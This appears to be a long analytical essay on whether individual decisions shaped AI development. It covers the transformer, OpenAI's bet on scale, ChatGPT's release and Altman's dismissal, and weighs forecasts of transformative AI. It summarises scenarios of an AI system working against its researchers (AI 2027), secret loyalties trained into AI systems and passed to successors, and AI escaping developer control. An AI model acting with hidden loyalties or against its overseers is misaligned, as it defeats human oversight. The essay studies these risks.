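Google could have kept the transformer design secret, or published it and then spent heavily on it. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes Brin, a co-founder of Google, as admitting that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little, and that it was too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. Sam Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI by taking it seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper*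 (2025).

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, compared older neural networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion. In remarks published by NVIDIA, he said the industrial revolution could have run on steam but "it would just have been a pain". By his account, language models without the transformer would have been slower and more expensive to build, but still possible. Researchers outside Google had also been adding attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to translation networks since 2014, so somebody would probably have found a similar design within a year or two. If Google had kept the design secret, its rivals might have been delayed for about as long, but no longer, because most of the eight soon left to found their own companies.

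OpenAI's emails show its decision to bet on scale almost month by month. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. In its own account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI says it discovered in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

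The emails show that Sutskever was strongly convinced that more computing would work. His evidence came partly from competitors. He pointed out that Google had just used a hundred times the usual computing to design an image classifier, and that Facebook had trained a network on 256 chips at once. But he had a poor idea of what more computing would work on. He did not yet expect the breakthrough to come from language, but from programs that compete against one another in games.

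The need for money led to a fight over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold most of the shares, at least at first. Sutskever and Brockman almost agreed, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure could leave him with absolute control over a general AI. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to prevent an AI dictatorship, including one by Hassabis. Musk stopped funding the laboratory that afternoon. Brockman later testified that Musk had wanted control partly to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk's emails from those weeks support the claim that he wanted control, but in them he also proposed reducing his share of the influence to about a quarter as the board grew.

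In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, made a structural argument that progress depended mostly on computing and data, that Google had far more of both, and that Google could copy anything OpenAI published. He saw no way for OpenAI to match Google's spending within a decade except by attaching itself to Tesla. Musk agreed, and left OpenAI's board the following month.

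Karpathy correctly predicted the cost but was wrong about who would pay it. By March, Altman was designing a capped-return investment for four or five large companies, and Microsoft later provided billions of dollars. If Sutskever and Brockman had accepted Musk's terms, or Altman had accepted Karpathy's advice, OpenAI might now be part of Tesla.

If OpenAI had not bet on scaling, Google was the obvious company to do so. In October 2019, before OpenAI built GPT-3, Google released a language model called T5 that was about seven times the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. DeepMind, however, underestimated scaling around that time and fell behind. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. Without OpenAI, models as good as GPT-3 would probably have arrived one to three years later, and Google might have kept them to itself for a while.

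### The people who left

Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded Anthropic with $124 million. He has said that he did not object to selling AI and had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He left rather than stay and keep arguing because, he said, arguing with somebody else's vision is "incredibly unproductive".

In *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History*, David Manheim gives two explanations for how OpenAI lost its lead, and doesn't think it's clear which is truer. One is that language models were so lucrative that no single non-profit could have kept them to itself. The other is that Altman lost the trust of the people who knew how to build them, and they became his competitors. Manheim thinks OpenAI was effectively alone in large language models until 2021, so on his account their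 departures ended a monopoly that might have given the world time to work on safety.

Later events support the economic view that such a split was likely. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, both left in 2024 to found their own companies. An Anthropic-like company would therefore have been likely by about 2024 even if the Amodeis had stayed. But a company founded in 2024 would have had no model ready in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had to decide whether to release one.

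### A hurried release

At least three companies could have released a capable chatbot to the public that year. Google had built one, LaMDA, by 2021. Fortune (2026) recounts that Shazeer, who had helped build it, left in frustration at the delay in selling it. Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes a team in awe of what it had made. Amodei knew that a release could bring his 50-person company fame and fortune, but he held Claude back. He later said, in a podcast interview reported by NDTV, that he had feared starting an arms race. Anthropic certainly delayed the release, though this explanation for the delay is flattering to the company.

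OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that people were not sure it was worth their time and that Altman favoured "just trying it", according to OODA Loop. Brockman told Forbes that none of them had been enamoured of it, in an interview quoted by Simon Willison (2025). Some staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and Brockman announced a million users within five days, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, Xataka On reported.

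Mallaby adds that OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Competition thus affected OpenAI through a mistaken belief that a phone call might have corrected. If a company would gladly wait as long as its rivals wait, a mistaken belief that one of them is about to move can be enough to start a race.

Two of the three companies had chosen to wait, which counts against the idea that competition made the release inevitable that autumn. But this is weak evidence, because a fourth company, Shazeer's start-up Character.AI, had opened its own chatbot to the public in September, two months before ChatGPT. A popular general-purpose chatbot would probably have appeared within several months to a year even without OpenAI's decision. It is harder to say whether it would have caused the same panic. Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby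 that this was wartime, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. If Google had released a chatbot first, at its own pace, the other companies might have stayed cautious for longer.

### Five days in November

Sutskever was among the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman for lack of candour on 17 November 2023. Testimony in Musk's case has since given an example of what worried Altman's colleagues. In testimony reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

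OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Then 738 of the company's 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to resign. Microsoft, which had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January, was ready to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The board asked Amodei to replace Altman and perhaps merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined. Altman was back in five days, with a new board, as Bouchard recounts.

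The staff and Microsoft, which was both an investor and a rival employer, had overridden the directors' formal decision. One engineer's resignation would have changed nothing, but if nearly all of them had left together, the directors would have controlled little more than an office and software they needed Microsoft's computers to run. Each part of this outcome depended on choices, even though it looks like the result of structure. Microsoft could have stayed out of the dispute, and the directors could have shown the staff their evidence or secured Microsoft's support before they acted.

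If OpenAI's directors had refused to reinstate Altman, he would probably have gone to Microsoft and taken most of the researchers with him. The move might have delayed their work by a few months. So the board could decide whether Altman ran OpenAI, but not whether he led most of its staff. Its decision could still have affected who owned the results, since a division of Microsoft would have had no non-profit overseeing it.

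Jensen Huang's absence from Nvidia for less than two weeks in November 2026 is much weaker evidence. During that time Nvidia sold chips that it had designed years earlier and that customers had ordered months before, and a successor had no time to change anything. A fall in the share price would not show how much investors valued him, because the reports about his conduct that led him to resign were also bad news about the company. Short absences were informative in the hospital study because it averaged a great many of them, but this single absence is compatible with Huang mattering enormously or hardly at all.

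### The decisions side by side

In the table, D marks a judgement documented in emails, testimony or published accounts, and I marks an inference. The delays are for the nearest equivalent, not an exact copy.

| Decision | Who decided | Next in line | Likely delay | Lasting difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and selling DeepMind | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (D) | Google Brain; Facebook as buyer (D) | 1–2 years for AI that learns games, little for the rest (I) | Google's ownership gave OpenAI's founders a reason to compete (D) |
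| Founding OpenAI | Altman and Musk, with Brockman and Sutskever (D) | Another well-funded rival to Google (I) | 1–3 years (I) | A non-profit at the front of the field (D); an earlier end to hopes of a single project (I) |
| Publishing the transformer | Google and eight of its researchers (D) | Others working on translation (I) | 1–2 years (I) | Rivals built on it at once (D) |
| Betting on scale | Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Amodei (D) | Google (I) | 1–3 years (I) | Which companies lead (I) |
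| Leaving to found Anthropic | The Amodeis and five colleagues (D) | Later leavers, such as Sutskever and Murati (I) | About 3 years (I) | Another leading developer, with its own policies (D) |
| Releasing ChatGPT | Altman and his executives (D) | Google, Anthropic, Character.AI (I) | Several months to a year (I) | Less caution about releases (I) |
| Dismissing and rehiring Altman | The board, then staff and Microsoft (D) | Murati in the interim; Amodei declined (D) | A few months at most (I) | A new board (D); more departures (I) |

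Each row removes one decision and keeps the other six. This makes everyone look more replaceable than they may have been, because the substitutes come from other rows. Google is the next candidate to have made OpenAI's bet on scale, but it moved quickly on chatbots only after OpenAI alarmed it. Anthropic could have released a chatbot in 2022 because its founders had learned to build one at OpenAI. Removing several decisions together could cause a much longer delay than any single row suggests.

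### When the computing was ready

A competing structural explanation for all of these developments is that the available computing power determined when they happened. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it only two years later, which seems to leave little for the decisions of Altman, Musk or Sutskever to explain.

The estimate limits how much credit they can claim for speed, since even a perfectly determined company could have had GPT-4 only about two years sooner. But it doesn't limit how much later the model might have come without them. The gap is short in a history that includes OpenAI, which had been trying since 2017 to buy as much computing as it could. OpenAI's efforts may be why the gap is short, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was unnecessary.

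The date of 2020 also depends partly on people's choices, because it is based on Nvidia's revenue, which depended on how many laboratories wanted chips for neural networks. Even when enough chips exist, somebody has to pay to run thousands of them on a single model for months. In January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on a path of certain failure because nobody would pay for this.

Better evidence for the structural view comes from what other groups were doing. Google announced a language model called PaLM in April 2022, before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3, though it took much less computing to train than GPT-4. Since Google was that close, a model like GPT-4 would probably have arrived one to three years later without OpenAI, rather than ten. The delay could have been longer if Google had seen no rival to compete with.

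### Discovery and copying

Companies now match one another's advances within months, which looks like the multiple discovery that Ogburn and Merton described. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first well-known "reasoning model", which it had trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it published the full version, R1, with an explanation of how it worked.

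Ten weeks was too short for DeepSeek to build R1 from nothing, but it already had a training method, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. That part of the work was independent. But OpenAI had also announced that its model improved steadily with more training of this kind and more time to think, which showed every competitor that the approach was worth a large investment. OpenAI hid the details of the model's reasoning, so DeepSeek still had to work out for itself how to achieve this. R1 is therefore good evidence that reasoning models would have come soon without OpenAI, perhaps within a year, but poor evidence that they would have come within ten weeks.

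In other cases, one lab clearly built on another's work. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump, and had acknowledged this in its papers. At the trial, Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" trained its Grok model on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Neither Grok nor OpenAI's use of the transformer, which it took from Google's paper, counts as an independent discovery.

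To tell copying from independent discovery, we need to know what the second group was doing before it heard about the first group's work. Independent discovery suggests that the first group was replaceable, whereas copying suggests that others depended on it. Suppose competitors can copy an advance in four months but would have taken 24 months to find it themselves. The first company leads for only four months, but its competitors get the advance 20 months early. If they would have found it themselves in five months, they get it only one month early. The lead is four months in both cases, so how quickly competitors catch up cannot by itself show that the leader was replaceable.

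A leading company that withholds an advance can slow competitors who would have copied it, but not those about to discover it themselves. Google's years of caution with LaMDA did little to slow OpenAI, because Google had already published the design OpenAI needed.

### A history without the early worriers

Manheim removes many of these people at once in a fictional history of AI. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, never talks to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody respectable worries about superhuman AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

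In this scenario, AlexNet still wins its contest, and researchers working on translation still develop the transformer, but nobody talks about general intelligence or raises billions to pursue it. In 2021 cloud-computing companies begin to sell modest language models as dull infrastructure, with little effort to make them polite or safe. By 2025 businesses use the models to answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. The first model the size of GPT-4 arrives only in 2026, about four years later than in reality, but better hardware has made such a model far cheaper to train, and companies catch up quickly. By 2028 machines run much of the economy, and people begin to study safety when it may be too late.

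Manheim wrote the story to challenge the assumption that the world would have had more time to make AI safe if the early worriers had kept quiet. In his version, the delay doesn't give people more time to prepare, because they don't know there is anything to prepare for. He says the story isn't evidence.

One commenter expected a much smaller difference. The commenter's best guess was that without Yudkowsky, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind, with other people and companies in the lead and less attention to catastrophe. The idea of thinking machines was widespread without him. Philosophy students read about the Turing test, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and futurists were using the growth of computing power to predict when machines would overtake people. Yudkowsky had introduced some founders to funders, but on this view, without him, other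 people would have met other funders a little later.

Manheim replied that people who argue like this don't take counterfactuals seriously, because they assume that technology could hardly have gone any other way. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had at the time, would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. Solar power was technically available in the 1970s and 1980s, but investors lost interest in it for a couple of decades. He also pointed to founder effects, the lasting influence of founders' beliefs on their companies, arguing that companies whose founders worried about AI from the start still behave very differently from those whose founders didn't.

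The commenter's estimate of a six-month delay looks too short. Google had the transformer, the chips, the staff and a working chatbot, yet Brin admits that it held back until OpenAI forced it to act. Manheim's account would lead us to expect this from a large company with a profitable search engine to protect. But Google was building very large language models, including T5 and PaLM, even when it wasn't selling them, which counts against Manheim's longer estimate. The commenter is probably right that the delay would have been modest by historical standards, though I think two or three years is more likely than one.

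Founders' influence is easier to see in what individual companies do than in where the industry ends up. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. A cloud company selling "dull infrastructure" would have had less reason to do either. The same fears also led Altman and Musk to start a second laboratory, OpenAI, and the Amodeis to start a third, Anthropic, each partly because they didn't trust the people already in the lead. The people who worried early about AI may have made individual companies more careful while also speeding up the race between them, and nobody has a good way to measure which effect was larger.

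## Do forecasts of transformative AI rest on trends or on choices?

Manheim's history without the early worriers changes some past decisions and works out what would have followed. Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, must account for decisions that nobody has made yet. Some extend a trend, which includes future decisions only as part of a growth rate. Others write a scenario in which imagined people make choices at particular moments. Those who expect slow adoption look to institutions such as hospitals, courts and regulators, which help decide how soon anyone can rely on a new machine. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a date but disagree about whether a different president or chief executive could change it.

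### Decisions inside a growth rate

Trend forecasts often track "effective compute", the arithmetic used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles without any change in the chips.

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then related each model's capability *C* to the arithmetic *F* used in training it:

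*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra arithmetic adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Ho and colleagues took *k* to be 0.168, the average for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but were made in the same way. The arithmetic needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

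Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective computing. If hardware use grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective computing grows 24-fold a year, and the capability arrives in log 1,000 / log 24, or about 2.2 years. If everyone in the world stops increasing their hardware use, effective computing grows only sixfold a year, and the capability arrives in log 1,000 / log 6, or about 3.9 years, a delay of about 20 months.

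*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The calculation leaves out people, but boards and investors agreed to this spending, and extending the trend assumes that people will keep approving such increases. That assumption is reasonable when there are many independent buyers, since one refusal hardly matters, but riskier when a handful of companies do most of the buying and one government could restrain several of them.

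If the head of one company had stopped its work while its rivals carried on at the same speed, she would have delayed the frontier by about four months at most. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. The delay could have been longer if the rivals had been copying her company's work, or had been racing only because she was.

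The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three LLaMA families imply different values of *k*. How much a decision to freeze hardware would delay the capability depends on where in this range the true rate lies. With no improvement in algorithms, the wait in the example would be 5 years, and a freeze would postpone the capability forever. With 50-fold improvement a year, the wait would be 1.3 years, and a freeze would add only six months.

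### Would algorithms keep improving during a freeze?

A freeze would probably slow algorithms too, because researchers find out whether an idea works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this dependence. In simplified notation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *A* is proportional to

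*E*ˢ/*A*ʰ

where *E* is the computing available for experiments, *s* is how much experiments help, and *h* is how quickly good ideas get harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing *s*/*h* times as fast. If computing then grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast as well, and so do capabilities.

In the example, suppose hardware use grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the wait would rise only from 2.2 to 2.8 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the wait would double to 4.3 years.

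Under a complete freeze, researchers would still find improvements, but at a declining rate. To illustrate with assumed percentages, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would take about 7 years if each doubling made further progress 10% slower, and about 14 years if each doubling made it 20% slower.

| Growth in hardware use | Wait if algorithms keep their pace | Wait if algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|
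| Fourfold a year | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Twofold a year | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |
| None | 3.9 years | 7 to 14 years |

Some algorithms also help only at a large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed many of the improvements from a small model and found that together these explained less than a tenfold gain. Much more came from the transformer, whose advantage over an older kind of network grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less arithmetic than the older network to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. During a freeze, somebody might invent an algorithm with a similar advantage and be unable to run it at the scale where it helps.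 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about algorithms that AI systems might discover.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If most of the sixfold yearly improvement came from these two changes, then a few teams at Google and DeepMind, rather than the whole field, were responsible for much of the trend, though others might have made the same changes a year or two later.

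In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer gives algorithms even more credit, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes one of his examples, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from the next stage, in which models learn by trial and error.

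Kaplan's account suggests that limiting the size of a single training run would leave much of AI progress unaffected. It doesn't show that algorithms would improve just as fast without more hardware. Anthropic made these advances while its spending on computing grew fourfold a year, and a model that is cheap to train may have required thousands of expensive experiments. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

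AI systems that do research could partly make up for missing hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing raised to the power 0.45. If AI increased research labour tenfold while computing stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. A freeze that began after such systems existed would therefore cause a much shorter delay than one that began before.

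Some researchers expect a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that algorithms that need scale make an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so growth in computing has little time to inflate their estimates. He has asked companies to publish the data that would settle this.

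### A committee votes

Human decisions are part of the plot of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027. Its researchers find signs that its newest system is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo about it to the press. With a Chinese competitor close behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the system.

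From here the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on with quick fixes, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to stop and reassess, and humans keep control, although a very small group of them holds most of it. Switching two votes would turn one result into the other, and switching one would produce a tie.

This gives individuals enormous influence, but only at that moment. Competition and automated research bring the committee to its decision and limit what it can do afterwards. In the slowdown ending, the vote helps partly because the president then transfers the computing power of weaker American companies to OpenBrain. Without that help, a chief executive who wanted to stop would have had to give up the lead.

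The close vote is not evidence that a real committee would be evenly divided. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the existence of two endings does not show how likely each one is. A scenario is useful for identifying a decision that might matter, such as who sits on an oversight committee and what evidence its members see.

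### Unless somebody slows it down

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since checked its predictions and revised them repeatedly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes to the forecasts.

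The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. The forecasters all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

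The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once we count the extra computing that a company would naturally give to faster researchers. If so, progress depends more on spending decisions than the November forecast suggests.

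Human choice enters the forecast through the exception for a slowdown. Suppose the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If there is a 10% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10%, or 64%. If the chance of a slowdown is 50%, the overall chance falls to 40%. Readers who quote only the 70% are assuming that there will be no slowdown. The forecasters themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

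Companies have begun to acknowledge this dependence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, and said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated to slow frontier AI development.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the head of one company could do little by pausing alone, because the others would continue. Her decision to build a transformative AI system might have a larger effect. They think China could probably steal the recipe once an American company had trained such a system, so one company's decision to build it could let several competitors have it sooner.

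Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He has long doubted that AI research can speed up much without more computing power and data.

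The disagreement over dates is separate from the one over human choice. Erdil co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, so someone can forecast 2040 and still believe strongly that the outcome is fixed. On that view, a leader could change the date but not the outcome. But a later date gives other people more time to prove the view wrong. If the decisive developments come in 2027, current officials and executives will make most of the decisions. By 2040, the United States will have held at least three more presidential elections, and most of today's chief executives will probably have been replaced. Each current leader would matter less, and voters and institutions would have more chances to change course.

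### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of these forecasts are wrong about which events will be decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers.

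Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A failure like that gives hospitals good reason to demand more evidence before they adopt another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they explicitly reject technological determinism.

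In their account, thousands of managers, professional bodies, insurers, judges and regulators make the important decisions. The head of an AI company could release a much better model next month but could not make hospitals trust it. A health minister could speed up or delay the model's use in one country's hospitals, but not in that country's law firms. No single leader controls the overall pace of adoption, though a legislature could change it considerably by deciding who pays when an AI system causes harm.

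The best objection is that AI companies also adopt AI, and they don't need a hospital's permission to let it design experiments or write the code for the next model. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI research is changing much faster than the factories did, and slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a brilliant system in a laboratory still has to learn how hospitals work, and that somebody still has to put it in charge. That reply is more convincing about the economy than about dangers that don't depend on customers, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control.

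Competition may also make caution hard to sustain, as it did among Pelto's reindeer herders. A careful hospital can survive beside a reckless one if patients and regulators punish recklessness, but a careful trading firm may not last as long. The speed of adoption therefore depends both on what institutions decide and on whether they protect those who decide to wait.

### Losing influence without a takeover

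In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if AI adoption succeeds, people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and companies have needed workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence beyond their formal rights. A state that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens because it needs less from them. If AI does most jobs more cheaply than people do, every state could end up in a similar position.

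Losses in one area would then cause losses in another. Companies that earn their money without human workers would lobby for rules that suit automated business. Governments that get most of their tax revenue from those companies would find it harder to refuse. AI systems would write more of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions. Nobody has to intend the result, so this may be what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process.

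A single leader could change very little once this scenario was well advanced. A chief executive who insisted on human managers would lose business to automated rivals, and a president who protected human jobs at great expense might see other countries pull ahead. Leaders would have more influence early on, while their governments still depended on people. They could, for example, give citizens lasting shares in automated companies, or pass protections for voting rights that later governments would find hard to undo.

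In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that people in such scenarios are far too passive. Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might stop it. Jedlička thinks people losing their work and influence would notice, argue about what was happening, organise, and provoke others to organise against them. Some countries might restrict AI while others embraced it. Although the scenarios include politics and culture, Jedlička considers them essentially technologically deterministic.

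Jedlička adds that upheaval could come before the technology. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life that happens because people expect very advanced AI and fight over how to respond. Its causes would include what people believe about AI as well as what AI can do. In such a period, the leader of a protest movement or a political party might matter more than the head of an AI company.

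Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition, but opponents need leverage to have an effect. In 2023 OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman's dismissal overturned by threatening to leave, which worked because the company could hardly operate without them. If AI had been doing 95% of the work, the threat would have been much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that people everywhere will lose this kind of leverage.

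People would be best able to resist early, while they are still needed, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. The idea of a social singularity is a reason to think they might act in time, since people can respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely this is. Conflict could also make things worse, since a government facing unrest at home might automate its police sooner.

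### A few people with a plan

Less dependence on people would also help anyone trying to take power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone planning a coup has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Military robots and automated officials might carry out such orders.

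Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state or company could openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Someone with access to the training process could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the systems they help to build.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop it.

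This forecast gives one person's character more weight than any other forecast in this section does. Two chief executives could face the same competitors with the same technology, and one might try to seize power while the other reported the opportunity to the authorities. Replacing one executive with a better one could therefore prevent the disaster, whereas it would hardly help in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty and exposed it could be just as important.

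Structure still affects how many people get the opportunity. If each person in a position to attempt a coup has a 2% chance of trying, and ten such people act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. We could estimate this risk without knowing who would make the attempt, even though any attempt would depend entirely on somebody's intentions. The calculation covers only attempts. A single group with exclusive access to a capable system would have a better chance of succeeding than one of ten groups with equally capable systems, which might watch and restrain one another.

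### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely philosophical disputes about how technology changes history. They call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini trace the division to disagreements about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress keeps accelerating.

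They count the American historian Henry Adams as an early transformationalist. In 1904 he derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output was doubling, and he later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that machines would cause a comparable break in history, and that the break was more certain than the technical means. Ten years later he added competition as a cause, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that every technology eventually stops improving, but held that another always takes over.

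Adams's use of coal is a good warning, because the trend was real but he had little reason to think that it also described human thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, and said only that a transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved possible. Fisher and Severini are right that strong transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, since calling an outcome inevitable means that no choice could prevent it.

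But they underestimate how far evidence can settle the dispute. Whether algorithms would keep improving during a freeze on hardware is an empirical question, and companies already have much of the data needed to answer it. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast between August and November 2026 mainly because of METR's estimate, and there is no sign that their view of what drives history had changed.

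Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger about what happens outside the laboratory. Given the same numbers from METR's assessment, Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect hospitals to take decades to change, and Kulveit and colleagues could expect elections to lose their importance. Comparing these expectations requires evidence from society. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests watching whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. However, some of the decisions that could have changed the result may already have been made by the time that evidence is clear.

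## Can people hold back a technology that competition favours?

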